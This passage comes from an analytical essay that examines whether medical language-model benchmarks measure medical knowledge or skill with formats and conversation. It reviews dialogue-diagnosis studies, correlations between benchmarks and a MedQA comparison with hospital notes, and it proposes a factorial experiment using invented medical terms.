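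The summaries make it possible to split the loss. If W is accuracy on the written case, C on the conversation and S on its summary, then

W − C = (W − S) + (S − C)

W − S is mainly the loss from facts that never came up, and S − C is the loss from having the remaining facts scattered over the conversation. GPT-4 lost 19.3 points in total, 15.1 from missing facts and 4.2 from scattering. Mistral lost 12.4 and 8.7 points, respectively. The split is approximate, because W − S also includes any loss from the patient's everyday wording or from errors in the summary. Still, these models seem to have lost more by not obtaining information than by failing to combine it.

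GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each scored 19 points lower in the conversation, and Mistral scored 21 points lower, so their order and the gaps between them barely changed. This supports only the weak form of the sceptical claim.

Removing the four options lowered accuracy even more. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 48.6% on the written cases, and was only 26.4% in conversation. Part of this fall was due to the benchmark's design, since some cases fit several diagnoses when there are no options to narrow them down.

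### All the facts, delivered in parts

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, removed the need to ask. They cut 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and gave a model one piece per turn, so it always received everything in the end. In one condition, the diagnostic question came last. In the other, it came first, and the model had instructions to wait until it had enough information. The table gives percentages for the 600 MedQA cases:

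| Model | Whole case at once | Question last | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question first, no final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 95.0 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 79.0 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 |

When the question came last, scattering the facts lowered GPT-5-mini's score by half a point and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about 3 points. Neither is still among the newest models, so scattering alone is probably a small problem for current ones, at least in cases of this length. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, lost 7 points.

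Answering too early did much more harm. Across the models, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, and laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an answer. GPT-5-mini usually corrected itself later, but a patient might already have acted on the first answer. The experiment can't show whether the models failed to follow the instruction to wait or misjudged how much evidence a diagnosis needs, which is an error of clinical judgment that doctors also make and call premature closure.

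The comparison between models also depends on whether unanswered cases count as wrong. The percentages for the question-first condition appear to cover only the cases that a model answered, and on that basis Claude's first answers score 11 points higher than GPT-5-mini's. If unanswered cases count as wrong, Claude drops to about 69% and GPT-5-mini stays at about 76%. MedGemma drops from 73.1% to about 36%, slightly below Med42. The models had the whole case by the last turn, so the usual reason for waiting no longer applied, and MedGemma could answer most of the same cases when the question came at the end.

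### Cases in which the model has to ask

The losses are far larger when a model must obtain the facts itself. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) converted 1,387 exam and journal cases into records with 24 fields, such as symptoms and test results. The models diagnosed each case without answer options, both from the complete record and by questioning a simulated patient for up to 20 turns.

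Fifteen models lost between 13 and 39 percentage points in conversation. GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 31.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 63.5% to 24.7%. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, fell less, from 60.6% to 35.9%, and overtook both. Unlike the results from CRAFT-MD, these results give the strong form some support, because the losses are unequal and large compared with the gaps between the models.

The models' conversations covered only 10% to 37% of the fields, so they had much less information to work with, and the drop doesn't mean that they reasoned worse about the same information. Most models also stopped before the 20-turn limit in most cases, and some almost always did.

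Asking more questions did not reliably help. Accuracy stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns, even though 90% to 99% of the questions were relevant. Kimi-K2.5 had the best accuracy in conversation, 42%, although it covered only 14% of the fields. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that models have trouble finding the facts that distinguish one diagnosis from another.

Accuracy also depends on how the patient talks. When the team varied the education level of simulated patients but kept the medical facts the same, accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the lowest and highest levels. An exam question written in clinical language would not reveal this weakness.

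### Why choosing a question takes medical knowledge

Deciding what to ask is part of a doctor's work, and medical schools examine it by having students question actors who play patients. So not all of these losses are evidence that dialogue benchmarks measure conversation skills instead of medicine.

Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, describe a consultation as a series of decisions about a patient whose true condition is hidden. After each answer, the doctor updates the probability of each possible condition. If the condition does not change during the consultation, their formula reduces to Bayes' rule:

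P(disease | answer) ∝ P(answer | disease, question) × P(disease)

In an invented example, a doctor considers influenza and meningitis equally likely, and 90% of patients with either disease have a fever. If the patient reports a fever, the probabilities stay at 50% each. A stiff neck occurs in 80% of patients with meningitis and 10% of those with influenza, so if the patient reports one, the probability of meningitis rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Both questions are relevant, but telling which is more useful requires knowing how often each disease causes each symptom. This would explain how a model can ask relevant questions nearly all the time and still gain little information.

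A drop in performance in conversation therefore shows that the knowledge a model displays on written cases is insufficient, not that it is unimportant. If a model obtains the necessary facts in 60% of cases and makes the right diagnosis in 80% of those, it succeeds in 48% of cases, and halving either percentage would halve that result.

One IMCS-21 task directly tests how well a program chooses questions. The program may ask a simulated patient about one symptom per turn, for up to ten turns, before choosing among ten diseases. The best program uncovered 29.5% of the symptoms that the patient had not volunteered and diagnosed 55.6% of cases correctly. A simple classifier that received every symptom diagnosed 70.6% correctly. Some of the 15-point difference may come from the programs' different ways of diagnosing rather than from the missed symptoms.

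Models that take better histories do not always diagnose better. In CRAFT-MD, dermatologists judged that LLaMA-2 had taken a complete history in 51% of a sample of conversations about skin diseases, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 and 71% for GPT-4. Yet LLaMA-2 diagnosed far fewer cases correctly than GPT-3.5. Johri and colleagues suggest that poor history-taking could reflect gaps in medical knowledge, which is plausible but cannot explain why LLaMA-2 took complete histories more often than GPT-3.5. Researchers could separate the two skills by having one model conduct the interview and another diagnose from the transcript.

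A limit on the number of turns in a dialogue task can lower a model's score without revealing a clinical weakness, and so can a simulated patient who doesn't know something that a real patient would. Johri and colleagues found that their simulated patients sometimes denied symptoms that the written case did not mention, which may have made the models look worse than they were.

### Real follow-up questions and complete consultations

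*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real exchanges in which patients ask a physician follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 41% on patients' first questions, compared with about 90% on MedQA, and the paper concludes that exam scores are weak evidence of performance with patients. The 41% may reflect strict grading against one physician's reply as well as the difficulty of real questions, but it can't reflect the length of the conversation, since it comes from the first turn.

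The paper also reports that by the third turn GPT-5 had lost 11% of its first-turn performance and Claude Haiku 27.5%, while GPT-4o had lost "only 8.0 points". These figures are hard to compare because the first two are percentages of the first-turn score and the third is in points. GPT-5's first-turn score was 41, so it lost about 4.5 points, which is less than GPT-4o lost. Some of the decline may also be due to harder questions, since patients ask something new at each turn.

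TeleMedBench has the most recent results, from November 2026. Its public part has 579 cases from medical journals and teaching materials. The model questions a simulated patient, who raises their own worries during the conversation. It can also open documents, order tests, arrange referrals and plan follow-up, and it writes a clinical note at the end. The model must pass separate assessments of its clinical decisions, communication and use of these tools in the same consultation.

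The best model passed all three assessments in 23.4% of cases. It may have done much better on each one alone, because a model that passed each assessment independently 62% of the time would pass all three only 24% of the time.

Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash were among the leaders on clinical decisions, but poor tool use lowered their overall results. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on something other than the quality of the care plan, as we would expect if the strong form of the sceptical claim were true. One tool-use criterion is purely about form, since it checks whether the note's content is in the right fields, not whether it is true. But a model also fails on tool use if it never opens a relevant test report or doesn't order a necessary test, and either omission would be a clinical error if a doctor made it.

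Models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions. They also made misleading or potentially harmful medical statements in more consultations. Zhu and colleagues caution that neither habit is necessarily the cause, since a longer reply contains more claims that could be wrong.

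## Comparing benchmark scores with each other and with clinical records

The experiments described so far changed the task, the input or the model's training. Researchers can also change none of these and instead give many models several tests to see which scores rise and fall together. If an extraction benchmark measures medical knowledge, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of medical knowledge and, ideally, on real patient records.

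### Same ability, different format

Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests measure the same ability or because they share a format. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to distinguish these explanations in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Researchers measure at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. Scores for the same ability in different formats should correlate more strongly than scores for different abilities in the same format. If they correlate less strongly, the scores depend more on the format than on the ability.

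For medical language models, the smallest version needs four tests: medical knowledge by multiple choice, medical knowledge in JSON, input handling by multiple choice, and input handling in JSON. Suppose that the differences between models on each test have four independent sources. These are general strength, which helps on every test, the ability tested, skill with the format, and chance. If general strength accounts for a share g of the variance, the ability for a and the format for f, two tests correlate by the sum of the shares they have in common:

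- same ability, different format: g + a
- different ability, same format: g + f
- different ability, different format: g

The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Mostly ability | Mostly format | Mostly general strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares g, a, f | 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.08, 0.04 |
| Same ability, different format | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
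| Different ability, different format | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The first two columns are easy to tell apart. The third is the likely situation for language models, because strong models are good at most things. In that column, ability still matters twice as much as format, but the two correlations differ by only 0.04. With 20 models, chance typically moves correlations of this size by 0.05 or more.

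General strength is also hard to interpret because it may include medical knowledge, careful reading and the ability to follow instructions, which tend to improve together when a developer builds a bigger or better model.

### Dental notes and cancer guidelines

One small study relates medical extraction scores to general instruction-following scores. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) had small open models find 19 types of information in dental notes. They ranked eight models by F1 on this task and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on two general benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical,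 was 0.786 with MMLU and 0.714 with IFEval.

Only the MMLU figure was statistically significant, but this doesn't mean that knowledge mattered more than following instructions. With only eight models, two neighbouring models swapping places on one leaderboard could produce the difference between 0.786 and 0.714. MMLU also covers far more than medicine. The extraction scores also depended on an unusual extra skill, because each model wrote, checked and revised its own prompts.

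In a larger comparison, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, from one with a billion parameters to GPT-4.1, on *MedGUIDE*, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions about the next step in a patient's care. They created the questions from 55 decision trees in American cancer guidelines. The models' ranking on MedGUIDE had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the professional medicine part of MMLU and 0.71 with their ranking on IFEval, a test of instruction following. They conclude that medical knowledge is an important component and that instruction following and step-by-step reasoning also contribute.

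The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the 0.71 alone. Models that know more medicine probably also follow instructions better, so MedGUIDE could correlate with IFEval even if following instructions contributed nothing. A partial correlation estimates what remains once medical knowledge is held constant. With M for MedGUIDE, I for IFEval and K for the medical knowledge test, it is

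r(M,I given K) = [r(M,I) − r(M,K) × r(I,K)] / √[(1 − r(M,K)²) × (1 − r(I,K)²)]

The 0.71 correlation is compatible with either a substantial partial correlation or almost none. The partial correlation would be 0.47 if IFEval and the knowledge test correlated at 0.60, but about zero if they correlated at 0.84.

The 0.85 correlation between MedGUIDE and the MMLU medicine questions may partly reflect their shared format, not just their shared subject. IFEval, by contrast, requires free-text answers. Campbell and Fiske's design would add a free-text knowledge test to check whether the correlation remains high when the formats differ.

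Some MedGUIDE questions may also require less knowledge than they seem to. In the example Li and colleagues give, the case description gives arsenic trioxide as the plan for consolidation therapy, and the correct option for the appropriate next step in that therapy is "Arsenic trioxide consolidation". A reader who has never heard of the drug could get this right, much as with the emrQA questions that contain part of their answers.

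### A statistical model of what benchmarks have in common

With many more models and tests, researchers can try to estimate the underlying abilities directly. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried this using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 non-medical tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles.

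The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by model size. So size explains some of the agreement, but among models of similar size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

Kearns's method, the structured capabilities model, estimates a few hidden capabilities from the scores. In simplified form, for task i and language model j:

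score(i,j) = Σₖ L(i,k) × C(j,k) + E(i,j)

C(j,k) = w(k) × log(size of model j) + U(j,k)

Here L is how heavily a task depends on capability k, and C is how much of that capability a model has. Model size predicts part of C, and U is the part it doesn't predict. E is error specific to the task. Kearns first transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for their S-shaped rise with model size.

In a simpler version without size or the transformation, one capability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. In the full version, the three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns argues that including size shows the dominant capability to be a stand-in for size. However, a version with the transformation but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant capability, and including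 size seems to have made little difference.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. These predictions were more accurate than an older method's on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

The thesis does not separate instruction following from knowledge, and could hardly have done so with its data. All 19 tasks are multiple choice, and the scoring software takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so no model can lose points for an unreadable answer. The error term can absorb effects specific to one task's format, but the effects of a format that all the tasks share would end up in the capabilities.

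The approach could still be useful for medical benchmarks. The leaderboard that supplied the data also lists IFEval scores. The approach would be close to Campbell and Fiske's design if researchers added several medical tests in different formats and gave the statistical model a separate term for each format.

### Exam questions and the matching hospital notes

A benchmark's scores can agree with those of every other benchmark and still predict performance on real cases poorly. Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA for this problem. Each correct answer on MedQA is a drug or a diagnosis, so for each question they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten doctors' notes that mentioned that answer under "Assessment and Plan". They compared seven models' accuracy on the exam questions and on the matched notes.

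They also report a model's accuracy on the notes when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. The last column of the table gives its accuracy on the notes when it had answered that question wrongly. This figure is not in their paper but follows from the other three, because a model's overall accuracy on the notes is p × (accuracy after a right answer) + (1 − p) × (accuracy after a wrong answer), where p is its accuracy on MedQA.

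| Model | MedQA | Notes overall | Notes, exam answer right | Notes, exam answer wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

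Every model did worse on the notes, and the ranking changed considerably. Llama 3 rose from sixth on MedQA to first on the notes, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but the correlation calculated from their printed figures is about −0.06, which is close to zero. With only seven models, the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

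They also conclude that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict success on similar real cases, because accuracy after a right answer is little higher than accuracy overall. That comparison understates the link, since the overall figure includes the cases that follow a right answer. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. GPT-4 shows almost no difference between them, but four of the models were at least two and a half times as accurate on the notes after a right exam answer as after a wrong one. For these four, a MedQA answer does help predict accuracy on the matching cases. The link might come from knowledge of the particular disease, or some diseases might be easy to recognise anywhere.

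GPT-4's score on the notes is especially hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer. A low score caused by missing answers, like one caused by Meditron's unreadable replies, may reveal little about what the model knows. Checking a benchmark against real records therefore doesn't remove the problem of format, because researchers still have to get an answer from the model and score it.

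The notes differed from the exam questions in several other ways. They had no answer options, and Alaa and colleagues found that adding more options to MedQA questions lowered every model's score. The notes also contained many more medical concepts, often irrelevant to the decision. The matching was also rough, as the authors acknowledge. For example, a note that mentions diabetes in its plan may mainly be about a broken hip. The low agreement between MedQA and the notes could come from any of these differences, so it is weak evidence that MedQA fails to measure medical knowledge.

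The authors present the experiment as a proof of concept, and with seven models and one medical centre it can't be much more. Its best-supported finding is that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment compared with the hospital's notes.

### The gap between exams and practice

In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), Gong, Bang and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classified 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. The review concludes that exam scores are a misleading measure of readiness for clinical work.

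The gap is much less clear in the review's own detailed table, where the best results on the multiple-choice knowledge tests range from 61% to 79%. The best result on MedAgentBench, a practice-based test in which models carry out tasks in a simulated records system, is about 70%, higher than on some of the exams. The scores also come from different models, all now old: GPT-4 for MedQA, o3 for HealthBench and Claude 3.5 for MedAgentBench.

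The percentages also measure different things, as Gong and colleagues note under the table. HealthBench's 60% is a score against physicians' criteria, while MedQA's 79% is the share of questions answered correctly. On DiagnosisArena, which uses difficult cases from leading journals, the best model scored 46% and practising physicians averaged 20%. The physicians' low average reflects how hard the cases are, not a lack of practical skill.

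The review's division of tests into knowledge and practice is itself questionable, because it counts questions from the Korean licensing exams as a test of knowledge but questions from the Swedish licensing exam as a test of practice.

Even if the gap were real and large, its cause would be unclear, because most of the knowledge tests are multiple choice and most of the practice tests are not. The comparison therefore changes both the ability tested and the format. Gong and colleagues report that accuracy is 30 to 40 points lower on open-ended questions than on multiple choice, a difference about as large as the gap they attribute to practice. But their main example compares DiagnosisArena with MedQA, which differ in difficulty as well as format.

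Average scores can't settle the strong form of the sceptical claim, because they don't show whether exams rank the models correctly. Checking this requires scores for the same models on both kinds of test, as in Alaa and colleagues' table.

### How often developers check

Few developers seem to collect such evidence. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed 56 medical benchmarks with MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria. A language model suggested scores based on each benchmark's paper and documentation, and three researchers corrected them.

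Only one of the 56 benchmarks came with data on whether its scores correlate with clinical performance. For about half, the developers discussed the question without data, and for the rest they did not mention it. For 73%, the developers did not check internal consistency, which is whether the parts of a test agree with one another. For 57%, they reported results from a single run, so a small lead on the leaderboard might be due to chance.

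These figures probably understate how much checking developers did, because they count only the checks described in a benchmark's documentation. But unpublished checks are little help to someone interpreting a score.

Even high internal consistency would not show that a benchmark measures medical knowledge rather than the ability to follow formats. If every item requires the same JSON layout, models that handle JSON badly will score badly throughout, and scores on different parts of the test will be closely correlated. In the invented example above, a shared format raises the correlation between two tests even when they measure different abilities.

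A more relevant check is to reword or otherwise alter the input and see whether scores change. MedCheck found that 88% of the benchmarks made no provision for testing this, and only three had a clear test of it. For most medical benchmarks, developers have therefore not published the evidence needed to assess even the weak form of the claim.

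## An experiment that varies medical knowledge and format separately

An experiment can separate medical knowledge from skill with formats more easily than correlations between benchmarks can, if it changes one while holding the other fixed. Researchers have tried parts of this. Mo and colleagues collected answers about their invented treatments both as labels and as free text, but mainly to check that their conclusions held in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues crossed two wordings with two answer formats in triage, but all four versions required much the same medical knowledge. Nobody seems to have crossed knowledge with format in an extraction benchmark.

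### Building the four conditions

A crossed design, also called a factorial design, tests every combination of two or more factors. For an extraction benchmark, it could work as follows:

1. Collect clinical notes in which annotators have marked the diseases, symptoms and drugs. Unpublished notes are best, because models may have memorised published ones.
2. Make a copy of each note with invented words in place of the medical terms, and change the reference answers to match.
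3. Give every model both versions under strict rules. The prompt prescribes a JSON layout, unreadable answers count as wrong, and a mention counts only if its boundaries match exactly.
4. Give every model both versions again under lenient rules. Constrained decoding guarantees a readable answer, and any span of the right type that overlaps the reference counts.
5. Calculate F1 for each model in each of the four conditions.

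The lenient rules change both the decoding and the matching. Researchers can separate these two effects by scoring every output under both matching rules, which requires no new answers from the models.

Researchers could also add factors, such as worked examples or a limit on answer length. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, but testing a carefully chosen half can be enough. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of how to train small language models, ran 16 combinations of five training options. Those 16 were enough to estimate the effect of each option and of each pair of options, provided that interactions among three or more were small.

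### Inventing the words

The copies should keep each note's grammar and context. *BIOMRC* (2020), a reading test, replaced biomedical names with numbered codes and restarted the numbering in each passage so that a model couldn't learn a code's meaning from other passages. In an extraction task, such codes would give away the answers because only the medical terms would have them.

Pronounceable nonsense words are less conspicuous. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, reattached the original grammatical endings to such words and used the same replacement for a word throughout a text. This method might turn "She takes metformin 500 mg twice daily for type 2 diabetes" into "She takes dralk 500 mg twice daily for type 2 prunth". The replacements should keep a plural "-s" but not medical endings such as "-cillin".

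Mo and colleagues checked their invented words against a dictionary and medical Wikipedia entries, then read 50 altered items of each kind to confirm that the replacement was complete. The software that takes a text apart and reassembles it can change it by accident. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) includes a separate control for such changes.

Replacing medical terms with nonsense words doesn't remove all the knowledge, however. Lupyan and Yang replaced nearly all the content words in 150 passages with nonsense and asked GPT-5.1 to translate them back. The translations' average similarity in meaning was 0.59 to the originals and 0.43 to random passages of the same genre. A clinical note with only its medical terms replaced would offer many more clues. In the example above, "type 2" and the dose point fairly clearly to diabetes and metformin.

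The experiment will therefore probably underestimate how much knowledge matters, and by different amounts for different models. Lupyan and Yang found that only reasoning models translated well. A strong model might lose few points on the invented terms because it uses its medical knowledge to work out what they mean. To check this, researchers could ask each model afterwards to translate every invented term.

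### The arithmetic

Suppose that one model gets the following F1 scores, in percent. All the numbers are invented.

| | Strict rules | Lenient rules | Gain from lenient rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real terms | 60 | 82 | 22 |
| Invented terms | 52 | 70 | 18 |
| Gain from real terms | 8 | 12 | |

Three calculations summarise the table:

- average format effect = (22 + 18)/2 = 20
- average knowledge effect = (8 + 12)/2 = 10
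- interaction = 22 − 18 = 12 − 8 = 4

Relaxing the format rules raises the model's score by 20 points on average, which supports the weak form of the sceptical claim for this model.

The knowledge effect is the 10 points that real terms add to the score on average. Under lenient rules, the model scores 82 points with real terms and 70 without them, or 85% as many.

The size of each effect depends on how much the researchers change each factor, so the results don't show that format matters twice as much as knowledge. A more elaborate layout would probably increase the format effect, and replacing only half of the medical terms would probably reduce the knowledge effect.

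The interaction means that real terms raise the score by 4 points more under lenient rules than under strict ones. Strict scoring may be missing some knowledge, for example when the model recognises a disease but marks the wrong boundary. But the interaction may also come from measuring in points. Lenient rules multiply the score by 1.37 with real terms (82/60) and by 1.35 with invented ones (70/52), so there is hardly any interaction in relative terms.

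Statistical software may report different coefficients for the same data, depending on how researchers code the two settings of each factor. If they use −1 and +1, as in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, the coefficients are 10 for format, 5 for knowledge and 1 for the interaction.

A paired bootstrap estimates how much these effects could vary by chance. Researchers draw a random sample of notes with replacement, as large as the original set, and recalculate all four scores and the effects on that sample. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each effect. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses 1,000 such draws to compare training methods.

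The draws should consist of whole notes, because mentions in the same note are not independent. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, drawing whole groups of related comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than drawing the comparisons one by one.

Estimating the interaction takes the most data. If the four scores are equally uncertain and equally correlated, its margin of error is twice that of either average effect. If the average effects have a margin of 3 points, the interaction would be 4 ± 6 points and could easily be zero.

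### What else changes with the words and the rules

A common drug name may be one or two tokens long, while an invented word with the same number of letters may be four. Copying more tokens gives a model more chances to make a mistake and uses up more of any length limit. Some of the 10-point knowledge effect could therefore come from the extra tokens in the invented words. Researchers can choose invented words with similar token counts, but models divide words differently, so a match for one model may not hold for another. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, handles a similar problem by estimating separately for each model how its score varies with the number of tokens per word.

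If the invented medical terms are the only strange-looking words in a note, a model can also raise its score on them by marking every word that looks strange. Replacing some everyday nouns with nonsense words in both versions of each note would make this strategy much less useful.

Lenient matching can reward vague answers. Suppose six of a note's ten sentences each mention one disease. A program that returns all ten sentences as diseases overlaps every reference mention, so its precision is 6/10, its recall is 6/6 and its F1 is 0.75, although it hasn't identified a single disease name. Researchers should report such a program's score alongside the models' scores, or give less credit for spans that are much too long.

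### A glossary, a news task and two groups of people

If invented terms lower the score because the model doesn't know what they mean, defining them should raise it again. Researchers could add a glossary to the prompt, defining prunth, for instance, as a condition in which the body can't control its blood sugar. The model would still have to infer that prunth is a disease. The glossary should also include words that aren't in the note or aren't of the requested type, so that it isn't just a list of the answers.

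Munnangi, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Definition Augmentation of LLMs for Biomedical NER*, did something similar with real terms. They gave GPT-4, now an old model, definitions from UMLS, the medical thesaurus, and asked it to correct its first answers. Its F1 on a sample of NCBI-disease rose from 54.7 to 60.9. Giving it the terms without their definitions lowered the score to 47.3, so the definitions seem to have mattered. But definitions of other diseases, taken from different texts, also helped, perhaps by showing the model what kind of thing counts as an answer.

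A glossary experiment therefore needs a second glossary with the definitions shuffled. In the hypothetical example, the lenient score is 70 with invented terms and 82 with real ones. If the correct glossary raised the score on invented terms to 79 and the shuffled one raised it to 73, the correct definitions would account for 6 of the 12 missing points. If neither glossary helped, unusual spelling would be a more likely cause of the loss, though the model might also be bad at using glossaries.

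Extracting the names of people and companies from news reports, with the same layout and scoring rules, would help to interpret both effects. If strict rules lower a model's score about as much there as on clinical notes, its trouble with format isn't specific to medicine. Replacing the names in the news reports with nonsense would also give a rough estimate of how much strange words lower scores. If they lowered scores by 6 points, perhaps only 4 of the 10 points lost on clinical notes would reflect medical knowledge.

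As another check, the experiment would also test laypeople and clinicians. Earlier studies with lay readers used real terms, so they couldn't show how much of an expert's advantage came from knowing those terms. Both groups would get the same rules and practice, and each person would see only one version of any note.

Suppose clinicians score 88 with real terms and 77 with invented ones, while laypeople score 80 and 76. The clinicians lose 11 points and the laypeople 4, so knowing the terms is worth about 7 points more to the clinicians. If both groups lost the same amount, the cause would probably be the strangeness of the invented words. If clinicians still scored well above laypeople with the invented terms, they might be using medical knowledge about the surrounding text, or they might be more careful readers.

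### The same design for a consultation

In a dialogue task, researchers could vary how the model obtains the facts. Each case would be a list of facts, each paired with a scripted sentence in the patient's words. In one condition, the model would receive all the sentences at once. In the other, it would have to ask questions, and a program would return the sentence that answers each one, or a fixed reply if the script doesn't cover it. Using a script would prevent made-up answers like those of the simulated patients, which sometimes denied symptoms the written case didn't mention.

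The model should choose its diagnosis from the same list in both conditions, so that the scoring stays the same when the way it gets the facts changes. A fixed list also avoids the need for a judge. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) shows that when a single language model rates the answers, its bias toward particular systems limits how reliable the comparison can be, however many test cases there are. With judges drawn from six current models, the limit on reliability for one conversation benchmark was 0.798, just below the usual threshold of 0.8.

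To vary medical knowledge, researchers could compare real diseases with invented ones that come with a reference sheet listing how often each disease causes each symptom. The sheet is necessary because nobody can diagnose a disease they have never heard of. It gives the model all the medical knowledge it needs to choose good questions.

Suppose that having to ask questions lowers accuracy by 30 points for real diseases but only 10 for invented ones when the model has the sheet. Much of the loss on real diseases would then seem to come from the model not knowing which questions distinguish them, which is a gap in medical knowledge. If the loss were 30 points in both cases, the sceptics' argument would be stronger, because the model would be asking poor questions about the invented diseases despite having the relevant facts. Testing real diseases with a sheet as well would check whether the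 invented diseases were just easier to tell apart.

### From one model's score to the ranking

The effects calculated so far concern one model's score, but the four conditions can also help to explain the gaps between models. A model's ordinary benchmark score, with real terms and strict rules, can be split exactly:

ordinary score = score with invented terms and lenient rules + average knowledge effect − average format effect

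For the model above, this gives 60 = 70 + 10 − 20. The next table calls it model A and adds two more invented models:

| Model | Invented terms, lenient rules | Knowledge effect | Format effect | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 66 | 11 | 29 | 48 |
| C | 69 | 2 | 23 | 48 |

The weak form holds for all three models, since each loses at least 20 points because of format. A leads both B and C by 12 points. Format accounts for 9 points of its lead over B, and the score with invented terms and lenient rules accounts for 4, while knowledge slightly favours B. Knowledge accounts for 8 of the 12 points in A's lead over C. The strong form therefore holds for the comparison of A with B but not for that of A with C.

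With many models, researchers can calculate the share of the differences in ordinary scores (S) that comes from the knowledge effect (K):

knowledge share = Cov(K, S) / Var(S)

Cov and Var are the covariance and variance across models. The other two parts' shares are defined the same way, and the three shares add up to 1. Researchers should calculate K and S from different halves of the notes, because a lucky score on a note would otherwise raise both and inflate the knowledge share.

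An alternative is to fit a mixed model to the results for individual mentions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes one that estimates an effect for each language model while allowing some questions to be harder than others. For the crossed design, the mixed model would need terms for knowledge, for format, and for how much each of these effects differs between language models. It would predict whether a language model finds each mention, which measures recall but ignores false alarms, so the bootstrap is still needed for F1.

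Many rankings are less certain than they look. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly, but only three did after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The experiment also needs enough models to support a claim about language models in general, because adding more notes would only make each model's scores more precise. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) used simulated ratings of learners' English. With only three models as raters, the estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

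### What each form of the claim predicts

The weak form predicts a format effect clearly larger than a margin the researchers choose in advance. To refute that prediction, they would have to show that the whole interval for the effect lies within the margin. An interval that merely includes zero isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect a real effect. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people working with AI, uses a margin of 1 percentage point in either direction.

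Researchers also need to check each model separately. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested moral judgments in English and Chinese and found that the language of the story had almost no average effect, because some models became harsher and others more lenient. Format could likewise raise some models' scores and lower others', as it did in the triage tests.

The strong form makes predictions about the gaps between models:

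| Result across many models | What it means for the strong form |
|---|---|
| Knowledge share clearly below one half, and the gaps mostly remain with invented terms | Supports it |
| Knowledge share clearly above one half, and the correct glossary restores most of the lost points | Refutes it |
| Every model loses about 10 points with invented terms, or gains about 20 from lenient rules | Neither supports nor refutes it, because the gaps stay the same |
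| Knowledge share below one half, but models can translate many of the invented terms | Leaves it undecided |

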